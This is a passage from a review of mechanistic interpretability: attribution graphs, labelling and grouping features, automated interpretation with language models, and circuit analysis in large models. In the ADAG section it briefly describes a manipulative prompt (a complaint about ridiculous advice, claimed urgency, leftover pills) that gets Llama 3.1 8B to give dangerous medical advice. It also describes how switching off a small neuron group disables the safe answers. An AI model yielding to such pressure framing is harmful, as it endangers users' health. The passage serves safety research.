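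Edge attribution patching subtracts the clean activations from the corrupted ones position by position, so the clean and corrupted prompts need the same number of tokens, with the answer in the same place. Each answer should be a single token, the two answers should differ, and the model should usually answer the clean prompt correctly.

For the acronym, a researcher might replace "Digital" with "Technical", which changes the answer from "DAG" to "TAG". This works only if the two words have the same number of tokens and "TAG" is also a single token. Even then, comparing the two prompts would mainly identify components that carry the letter D or T. It would miss most of the components that make the model write an acronym at all, because both prompts call for one. Finding those would require a corrupted prompt of the same length that doesn't call for an acronym, which is harder to write.

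Their toolkit, CircuitKIT, automates part of this. The user writes a template for the clean prompt and another for the corrupted one, and the program fills them from the rows of a dataset. By default, it drops pairs whose prompts differ in length. If the user has no corrupted prompts, it can make them by swapping a name for another of the same type, swapping a word for another of the same part of speech, or reversing who does what to whom. Before the search starts, it checks the dataset for problems such as duplicate pairs and answers longer than one token, then grades it green, yellow or red. These checks can't detect a well-formed pair that tests the wrong difference.

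An attribution graph needs no corrupted prompt, which saves a lot of this work. The researcher chooses an output token instead of a metric, but still has to set a threshold for how much of the graph to prune.

### Labelling the features

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues found that the raw graphs were not particularly useful on their own, and they count their interactive viewer among their most important contributions. In the viewer, a researcher can click on a node to see its incoming and outgoing edges, label it, and pin it to a smaller graph.

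A natural way to read the acronym graph is to start at "DAG" and look for the features with the strongest edges into it. To label a feature, a researcher reads text snippets that activate it, from most to least strongly, and checks which output tokens it promotes or suppresses. Features in early layers are usually easy to label, because many respond to one word or a few related ones. Many features in late layers are also easy, because they promote one token. The features in between are more abstract, and the researcher may also have to look at their neighbours in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started with labels from an automated pipeline, but they generally found human labels more reliable.

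A feature just before the output promotes "DAG" as a whole. It gets input from features that promote D, A or G in the right position, some of them through features for "DA" as the first two letters. The single-letter features get theirs from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features that represent being inside an acronym, or following an N that starts one, also promote "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't explain.

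### Grouping them into supernodes

Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to different capitalisations and contexts. Only the initial D matters on this prompt, and all three feed the same later features, so the researchers merged them into one supernode. In other cases they grouped features that respond to similar text, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they wanted to make. They generally wanted grouped features to promote each other and to push later features in the same direction.

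The groups can contain odd features. In a graph for a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the researchers' "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They kept it because it had a relevant role on that prompt.

Grouping also changes the numbers in the diagram. The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the edges between their members, and members of the receiving group count for more if more of their input comes from outside the group. Suppose the group for "DA" has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, 60% of it from "Digital". The second gets half its input from the first, and 20% from "Digital". The edge from "Digital" to the group is then

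(1 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.47

If the researcher leaves out the second feature, the edge is 0.60. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their groups are and left that judgment to readers.

The researcher then leaves out the "boring" parts, which Lindsey and colleagues say usually make up a large fraction of the active features and edges on a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a program could find and exclude features that are active on every prompt in a family, but they leave this to future work.

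A diagram made this way can cover little of what the model does. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) examined a public graph that people had annotated by hand. It came from the small open model Gemma 2 2B, run on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The annotators had put 21 features into five groups. These groups had a completeness score of 0.70 but a replacement score of 0.30, so less than a third of the influence on the answer could be traced from prompt to output through labelled features. The graph that Birardi and Paulo generated for the same prompt had 1,182 features.

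### Turning the diagram into an experiment

By this point the researcher's explanation is that the model picks up the first letter of each word, puts the letters in order and outputs the result. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model.

Changing a feature to test its effect takes several more decisions. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding a change at every layer as the model runs could count the same effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already alter layer 3. So the researchers calculate the changed MLP outputs once, hold the MLPs at these values up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally from there. Choosing too late a layer can hide a real effect. For example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond, and any of those inside the fixed range can't respond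 properly.

The researchers also had to choose how strongly to suppress each group. The group for "A as the second letter" needed five times the strength. They think this is partly because it contains one feature, while the group for D contains six, and partly because it acts on the answer through the "DA" group.

The results mostly fit the explanation. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" group. Lindsey and colleagues, who used the same method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which helps prevent them from fitting the explanation to the results. This safeguard is only partial, because Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc and guided by what worked.

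Some experiments require another graph. To replace "Texas" with "California" in the Dallas prompt, the researchers first had to find Haiku's California features, so they wrote a matching prompt about Oakland and labelled its graph too. A researcher who avoided writing prompt pairs at the start may still have to write some later.

### Hours per graph and the success rate

Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained researcher can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. They consider this drastically faster than starting a research project from scratch. That is easy to believe, since every link in the indirect-object study took its own set of patching experiments.

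Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this is hard to quantify precisely. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The table below applies these rates to a thousand prompts. The first column assumes that failed graphs take as long as successful ones. The second assumes that the researcher recognises a failure after ten minutes and moves on, which is optimistic.

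| | All graphs read in full | Failures dropped after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 1,000–2,000 hours | 375–625 hours |
| Prompts explained | 250 | 250 |
| Time per explained prompt | 4–8 hours | 1.5–2.5 hours |

Reading every graph in full would take one person working 1,800 hours a year about seven to thirteen months, not counting validation. A company could easily pay for that. The 750 unexplained prompts are a bigger problem, because hiring more people to read the same graphs would not necessarily explain them. The unexplained share could be higher or lower on other prompts, since the researchers chose which ones to try.

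Each graph covers one token, so a thousand graphs would cover only a single 1,000-token answer.

### Why the labour is hard to remove

Ameisen and colleagues concluded that no automated method could produce the range of feature groups they needed, although grouping looks like the easiest step to automate. They had tried clustering features by their decoder vectors, which puts features together if they write similar things to the residual stream, and by their edges in the graph.

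This is probably because the right grouping depends on the question. In the Dallas graph, one of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas. Only the Texas part matters for naming the capital, but the legal part might matter more on a prompt about Texan courts. A fixed measure of similarity can't account for this. The finding dates from March 2025, and language models can now do some of the grouping. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), their groups scored at least as well as human ones on two automated tests of interpretability.

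People can mislabel features even when they take care. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made numerous mistakes when they relied on text examples alone, even for addition, where researchers can check every possible input. They took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

Wherever the feature is active, the next number ends in 5, so both labels fit every example. They differ only on sums where the feature is inactive, such as 7 + 8, which a list of activating examples doesn't include. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 1,000 end in 5, but only 200 of these add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The wrong label would predict activity on at least 800 sums where the feature should be inactive.

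The researchers also had trouble telling apart features that track a number's rough size at different scales. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers, but the researchers could not tell from the text examples whether this was true or whether those numbers were just common in the dataset.

Most features can't be tested on a complete set of inputs like the 10,000 sums. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much harder for features related to refusing requests, which may come in dozens of gradations, and they say their labels are typically much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature is active. They still found that imperfect labels were enough to reveal a lot of structure in the graphs. That seems right for a rough explanation like the one for "DAG", where it hardly matters which capitalisations of "Digital" activate a feature most strongly. Coarse labels are a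 bigger problem for someone who needs to know whether a safety-related feature will be active on a new request.

### From one prompt to a general mechanism

The acronym graph shows how the model completed one name, but not whether it uses the same steps for a longer name or for one whose initials don't form a single token. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" and not general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds two numbers in general.

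A model's general method may look different from what graphs of individual prompts show. The review cites evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but graphs for single sums show a separate lookup-table feature for each combination of inputs. Researchers usually discover patterns like the helix by studying many related prompts together, and the review leaves merging graphs automatically to future work. By the time of the review, users of the public website Neuronpedia had generated over 7,000 graphs. Reading them all at one to two hours each would take one person roughly four to eight years.

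Feature splitting makes graphs hard to compare by hand and can hide a shared mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the overlap they find between prompts as a lower bound on how general a mechanism is.

The virtual weights between features could in principle replace this comparison, but many of them are accidental, a problem known as interference. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. To filter them, the researchers multiplied each weight V by a measure of how active the two features are together:

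adjusted weight = V · E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, and E is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on the places where the target is strongly active. Four invented connections show what the filter does:

| Virtual weight | Source's weighted average activation | Adjusted weight |
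|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 |

The filter correctly removes the first connection, between two features that are never active together. With the filter, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But the filter ranks the third connection above the second, though the third's weight is only a tenth as large. It also removes the fourth connection, even if that connection is a real case of suppression.

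Ameisen and colleagues avoided much of the interference in their work on addition by using only the features active on a set of related prompts. To do the same for acronyms, a researcher would first have to decide which prompts belong in the set.

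## Language models as interpreters of circuits

Choosing related prompts, labelling features and grouping those features take people a long time because each task requires a lot of reading. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Anthropic trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. If one person spent a minute on each and worked 1,800 hours a year, labelling them all would take about 280 years. Researchers therefore have language models do some of the reading. They first used the models to describe single neurons, and now have programs that group the features of a whole attribution graph or answer questions about it.

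### Describing one neuron at a time

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the basic method of automated interpretation in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It works like this:

1. Run the model under study on a lot of text and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show a second language model, the explainer, some excerpts that activate the neuron strongly, and ask for a short description.
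3. Give the description to a third model, the simulator, along with text that has no activations marked. Ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Score the description by how well the predictions match the real activations.

For the last step, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use the Pearson correlation. If a is the real activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

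r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)² )

A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0. Here is an invented neuron with two possible labels:

| | moved | from | Texas | to | Ohio | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | |
| Predicted from "Texas" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "US states" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.79 |

The narrower label scores higher only because the text mentions a second state. On text that mentions only Texas, both labels would lead to the same predictions and the same score. How informative a high score is therefore depends on the text used for scoring. People ran into the same problem when they labelled addition features from examples.

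The first results were poor. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (1.7%), according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Researchers have since changed most parts of the method. ADAG describes what activates neurons using two small Llama models, an explainer and a simulator, that Choi and colleagues fine-tuned in 2024. It describes how neurons affect the output using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. It generates up to 20 descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description written in one attempt tends to be vague, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Its agents revise each description after checking it against the neuron's activations.

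Many studies also replace the simulator with a simpler detection test. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five activating excerpts and the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then got a description and ten excerpts, and had to pick the five that activate the feature. It was right 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

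Labels can still differ a lot between explainers. Neuronpedia lists several automatic labels for one feature of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled it "the impact, the most, the risks". GPT-5 mini described it as a detector of common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be". Both labels fit the word "the", but only the second predicts activity on "is".

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues found that automated interpretation scores can be similar for trained transformers and ones with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, but different words still enter it as different vectors, so some of its features will probably respond to particular words. A description such as "fires on the word Texas" can therefore be accurate even if the feature plays no part in any useful computation.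 To learn whether a feature matters, researchers have to change it and see how the model's output changes.

### Grouping features by their behaviour on related prompts

Even with a good description of every feature, a researcher still has hundreds of nodes to sort. Birardi and Paulo automate the sorting with a method they call probe prompting. It uses a language model only in the first step:

1. Give the language model the original prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". It picks out the main concepts and writes four or five similar prompts about them, such as "A state in the United States is Texas".
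2. Run the model under study on these probe prompts, and record where each feature is most active.
3. Use fixed rules to give each feature one of four roles and a name.
4. Merge features with the same role and name into a supernode.

If a feature almost always peaks on the same content word, the rules label it a detector for that word. If it peaks on several related words, they label it a concept, and if its activity is diffuse, a relationship. The fourth role covers features in later layers that peak on function words just before a particular word, which they seem to promote. One feature in the Dallas graph peaks on "is", but on the probe prompts it also peaks on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the program names it "Say (capital)" instead of treating it as a feature for "is". Because the rules are fixed, a researcher can see which threshold produced a label and change that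 threshold.

For the Dallas prompt, the program put 458 features into eight groups. These groups had a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for the groups made by humans, which contain far fewer features.

The better test is whether the groups can be used to control the model. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. They tried to switch the answer from each of the other 49 states to Texas. This worked for 40 states with the program's Texas groups, 38 with the human ones, and none with random features. The human and automatic results are too close to rank one method above the other. Nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs by hand, so the program supplied those groups in both cases, and the comparison covers only the Texas groups.

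They then used the method on all pairs of states and on three other subjects. The table shows how often the model switched to the intended answer.

| Subject | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
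| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of labelled groups for each pair and counted the best one, but made only three attempts with the random features. They also searched for a strength that worked. These extra attempts can't explain a gap as large as the one for state capitals, but they raise the absolute success rates above what a user would get with one fixed setting.

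Unexpectedly, the random features weakened the original answer more than the labelled groups did in three of the four subjects, though they rarely produced the intended new answer. Checking only whether the old answer disappears could therefore make a meaningless group look important.

This method still requires some human work. Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds on trial graphs and didn't measure how much the results depend on them. They also decided which parts of each subject to swap, namely the input, the intermediate step and the answer. All four subjects have this structure. The treatment of function words didn't carry over cleanly to French.

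### Grouping neurons by causes and effects

ADAG needs no list of roles. It groups neurons by which input tokens activate them and which outputs they promote. Arora and colleagues start from a set of related prompts, trace the important neurons with RelP, the gradient method from their earlier study of neuron circuits, and compute two lists of numbers for every neuron on every prompt:

input attribution of token i = (vector of token i) · ∂(activation)/∂(vector of token i)

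output contribution to token j = activation × ∂(logit of j)/∂(activation)

Together these lists form the neuron's attribution profile. It captures long-range effects that researchers can easily miss when they look only at the words on which a neuron is active. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

For each pair of neurons, the program then computes the cosine similarity of their input lists (a) and of their output lists (b), sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). For example, if two neurons respond to the same words but affect the output in almost unrelated ways, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.50 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. If their effects on the output are opposite, the harmonic mean is zero. This separates neurons that promote an answer from neurons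 that suppress it, whose effects would cancel out if a researcher amplified them together. A standard clustering method forms the groups from the average similarities, but a person has to set the number of groups.

Finally, language models describe each group's inputs and outputs separately. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with those of a human expert on eight groups that people had chosen for the Dallas prompt. The average scores from the simulators were:

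| | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Descriptions of outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The language model had a clear advantage because its result was the best of 20 attempts, selected with the same kind of score used in the comparison. The average also covers only eight groups, so a few of them can change it. On the inputs of the "say Austin" group, the human scored 0.67 and the model 0.44. The result is still good evidence that a language model can write usable descriptions of sensible groups.

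ADAG then analysed the Dallas prompt from start to finish. The model normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers switched off a group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" instead. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect when switched off alone.

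ADAG is meant to explain new behavior, which is harder to grade than replicating a known circuit. Arora and colleagues therefore also studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about ridiculous advice, claims to be in a hurry, and asks about five leftover pills. ADAG traced the prompt and many rewordings of it, and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers then switched groups off or doubled their activations, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 50 answers in each case. Without any change, 28% of answers were harmful.

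| Automatic label | Neurons | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |

A group of 13 neurons seems to account for much of the model's safe behavior on this prompt, although switching them off also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. The second group responds to the word "ridiculous", which suggests that the prompt works because of the user's complaint.

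The labels are less reliable than the groups. "Ridiculous-to-introductory" is hard to understand without looking at the neurons. "Urgent medication reminders" is worse because it sounds clear but is probably wrong. Arora and colleagues looked at where that group acts and concluded that it seems to handle instruction-following in general. Someone who read only the label would have thought the model needs a concept of urgent medication to give the harmful answer.

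### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues tried the simplest approach, which is to give a language model the feature descriptions and ask it to group them. GPT-5 mini does this in three phases:

1. It gets the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens, and proposes named groups.
2. It gets the other features in batches of 50. It assigns each one to an existing group, leaves it out, or occasionally starts a new group.
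3. It reviews the result, drops irrelevant groups, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

The whole process, including the descriptions, costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. Doing it by hand takes a researcher one to two hours.

Patel and colleagues compared the groups with human-made groups on 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B. A language model wrote a description of each group from the descriptions of the group's features. It then had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group and which five of ten text excerpts activated the group's features.

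| Groups | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The feature test is biased towards the automatic groups. GPT-5 mini grouped features with similar descriptions, and the test then checks whether the descriptions in a group are similar. People often group features for other reasons, such as their edges in the graph. The text test is fairer because it uses the original excerpts, and the two kinds of group do about equally well on it. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges gave much the same results. This makes it unlikely that the results are merely due to GPT-5 mini rating its own groups higher, but the feature test is still biased.

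The second experiment used 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 of them, the program found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". It missed the step in two, and the pruned graph for the last question had no features for it. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying them raised it, so the groups affected the answer and did not just have plausible labels. However, the researchers knew what to look for in every graph, and their instructions to GPT-5 mini use states and places as examples.

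The program failed on addition. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 sums of two- and three-digit numbers, and a language model judged that only 12 of the resulting 1,885 groups named any arithmetic mechanism. About 65% named something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and another 29% named a generic numerical output. The program didn't recover the separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum that people had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

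These uninformative groups still scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test in a sample of 20 graphs, which is the clearest evidence against relying on such scores. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it is informative. For example, a group of features that all respond to the digit 4 is coherent but does not explain the addition. To explain it, the program would have to detect that one feature combines a 6 with a 9. This is rarely obvious from the text examples, and the program does not use the edges between features, where a person would look for it.

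### Searching a thousand graphs

Low costs let researchers search for unexpected behaviour instead of studying one chosen prompt. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia and had the program annotate a graph for each. GPT-5.4 then rated every graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, such as whether it contains an important concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. People reviewed ten graphs selected using these ratings and found two of them interesting.

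The first came from the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma completes with "Fork". Many features related to rivers were active, though the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that the model was planning ahead. This is possible, but "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the river features may only have helped Gemma choose "Fork". Suppressing them and checking whether "River" disappears from the later text would help distinguish the two explanations.

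The second graph was for a sentence about an Academy Award. It contained separate groups for animation, documentaries and other award categories, which suggests that the model evaluates several possible answers in parallel.

At about 5 cents each, 1,000 annotations cost around $50, plus the cost of the ratings. A person would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours to annotate the same graphs. This is already a worthwhile way to find candidates for closer study. It can't yet show how often a mechanism occurs, because nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs and the program may have missed interesting ones. If the labels are as coarse as they were for addition, GPT-5.4 couldn't have detected an unusual mechanism behind them.

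### Answering questions and running experiments

A researcher usually has a specific question, and answering it may not require annotating the whole graph. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a system of several language-model agents to answer such questions. The user asks, for example, whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents then follow connections through the attribution graph over several steps and write an answer. The agents are existing language models with no further training. For each type of question, the researchers write a prompt and add suitable tools, such as one that amplifies or suppresses transcoder features.

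One of their tests concerns probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. A probe meant to recognise a person's profession might rely on gendered words because those words correlated with profession in its training data. The agents have to spot such spurious features in the graph behind the probe's prediction.

Another test uses "taboo" models, which give hints about a secret word without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. The word doesn't appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learned to give. The agents have to find the word by examining the graph.

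Tan and colleagues report that their system roughly matched or outperformed task-specific methods that don't use the attribution graph. Where the system only matched these methods, the graph gave no measurable advantage. The taboo test has a definite right answer, so a merely plausible explanation is less likely to pass it than most tests of automatic labels. But an agent can find the secret word without understanding how the model avoids saying it.

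The next step would be an agent that plans the whole investigation. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes one that would start from a user's complaint about a wrong answer, form a hypothesis about the cause, choose among tools such as activation patching and feature steering, and correct the error. This is a research plan, not yet a working system.

The agent that Haklay and colleagues tested on the components of known circuits already does part of this. Grading it by comparing its descriptions with published ones can mislead, because the published ones can be wrong too. For example, an agent that disagreed with the doubtful "previous-token" label in Pythia-160M might deserve a better grade than one that agreed.

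Another disadvantage of testing on published circuits is that a language model could give the right explanation from memory. The indirect-object circuit has been public since 2022, so recent models were probably trained on descriptions of it. The Dallas example, which probe prompting, ADAG and the program by Patel and colleagues all used, has been public since March 2025. A fair test needs a behaviour that nobody has written about, or a model into which researchers have built a known mechanism.

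The models in these studies were small as well. Probe prompting and the program by Patel and colleagues ran on Gemma 2 2B, and ADAG ran mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with some analysis repeated on Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 mini and the Claude models that helped interpret them are much more capable, although ADAG's input descriptions came from a fine-tuned Llama model the same size as the one it described. A company interpreting its best model won't have a more capable one to help. Labelling a feature may not require one, since it mostly involves finding what some excerpts have in common. Designing an experiment to test an explanation may be more demanding.

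### Are most neurons already readable?

All these methods need units that have describable meanings, and most researchers had believed that ordinary neurons are too mixed for that. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, challenged this view in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He reported an audit of neurons in Qwen3-32B, which IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes as preliminary. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audit counts these two "poles" separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes the estimates:

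| Share of neuron poles | Cammarata's judgement |
|---|---|
| About 90% | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | not yet understood |

Cammarata argues that researchers often mistook a broad concept for a mixture of unrelated ones. The best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

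He attributes many other cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. In his view, such meanings share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, whereas superposition would mix unrelated ones.

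The new 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 come from different models, though readers quickly compared them. For GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 2023 figure, Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used current AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons and now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points. However, the 70% is the share of neurons judged to have one main meaning, while the 1.7% is the share that older tools managed to interpret. Better tools have probably made a large difference, but these two numbers don't measure how large.

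Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" shows why this is hard to settle. Cammarata can describe how one meaning grew out of the other, so he counts them as related. But someone who knows only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself". A circuit researcher needs to be able to predict this, because the neuron may be active on a prompt for either reason. Even if Cammarata is right about how the meanings developed, the neuron could still be hard to use in a circuit.

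The audit may also find a common theme where none exists, because a capable language model can probably connect almost any set of excerpts. One check would be to mix excerpts from two unrelated neurons and count how often the same audit finds one main job. Another would be to run the audit on a network with random weights, given what Heap and colleagues found. The audit would be much more convincing if both figures were low.

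The experiments by Patel and colleagues give a less favourable picture of neurons. They reran their program on the 100 capital questions with Gemma's neurons in place of transcoder features. It grouped 60.2% of the transcoder features but only 21.6% of the neurons, and they suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. For a question about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont but the neuron graph didn't. These results don't refute Cammarata's estimate, because Gemma 2 2B is a much smaller model and he expects larger models to have narrower neurons. The program also leaves out neurons whose meaning is clear but irrelevant to the question. But even if most neurons are readable, a program that works from short descriptions may not be able to use them yet.

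Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could take part in a dangerous plan when it is active together with a neuron for something harmless, such as socks. Even accurate labels for single neurons would not reveal this, because the meaning depends on the combination. Cammarata, by contrast, expects that each neuron researchers understand will make its neighbours easier to explain. Neither claim has been tested on a whole network.

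Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and has promised the details in a technical companion paper. The paper had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the dispute. Without it, other researchers can't check the audit's method for deciding whether a neuron has one main job, or how often two people would agree on the answer.

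## What has been done on frontier-scale models

Cammarata's figures describe individual neurons. Tracing how the parts of a large model work together takes more effort, and the published attempts differ widely in how much of that effort was automated.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model from 2022, answers a multiple-choice question with the right letter. They did the analysis largely by hand. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, and ACDC would take far too long on a model of this size.

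The researchers needed a model of this size because the smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, when the researchers scored the letter of each option and when they scored its full text. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right.

| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
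| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion model has a little of the knowledge but can't turn it into a letter.

Lieberum and colleagues limited the study to six subjects that Chinchilla does well on, and started at the output. If the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions from all heads and MLP layers. A single forward pass therefore shows how much each component adds directly to each letter:

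direct effect on a letter = (logit contribution to that letter) − (average contribution to A, B, C and D)

Subtracting the average removes components that only make the model answer with a letter, since they favour all four letters equally, and leaves those that affect which letter it gives.

Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 of Chinchilla's 5,200 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the positive direct effect, averaged over 128 prompts. When they replaced the values of all 45 with those from a different question, they recovered most of the model's accuracy on that other question. When they patched the components one at a time, however, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this.

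The next steps were manual. The researchers looked at where the heads attend and sorted them into four groups, without sharp boundaries:

- Correct Letter heads attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output.
- Single Letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Amplification heads seem to strengthen information that is already in the residual stream.

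All these heads attend to the labels rather than to the text of the options, so the information about which option is right must come from elsewhere in the model. Working backwards, the researchers found head 24.18, which attends to the text of the right answer and affects where the Correct Letter heads attend. The S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small affect where the Name Movers attend in much the same way.

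To work out what the Correct Letter heads respond to, Lieberum and colleagues then reduced each head's queries and keys to three dimensions, with no loss of performance. That number may reflect the task more than the model, since any four points fit into three dimensions after subtracting their average. The researchers guessed that these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list" and tested the guess by changing the prompts. New separators between the options made no significant difference. With random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to play no part.

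The heads therefore seem to respond partly to an option's place in the list and partly to the particular letters. A short label can't express this mixture, so someone relying on the label would not know how the heads behave on options marked 1, 2, C and D.

This study is good evidence that patching and direct-effect calculations work on a model hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 Small, but much weaker evidence that the explanations scale. The researchers describe parts of their circuit diagram as unproven, and they cover only how Chinchilla chooses the letter, not how it knows the right answer. Anthropic's researchers ran into the same limit two years later when they traced a multiple-choice answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

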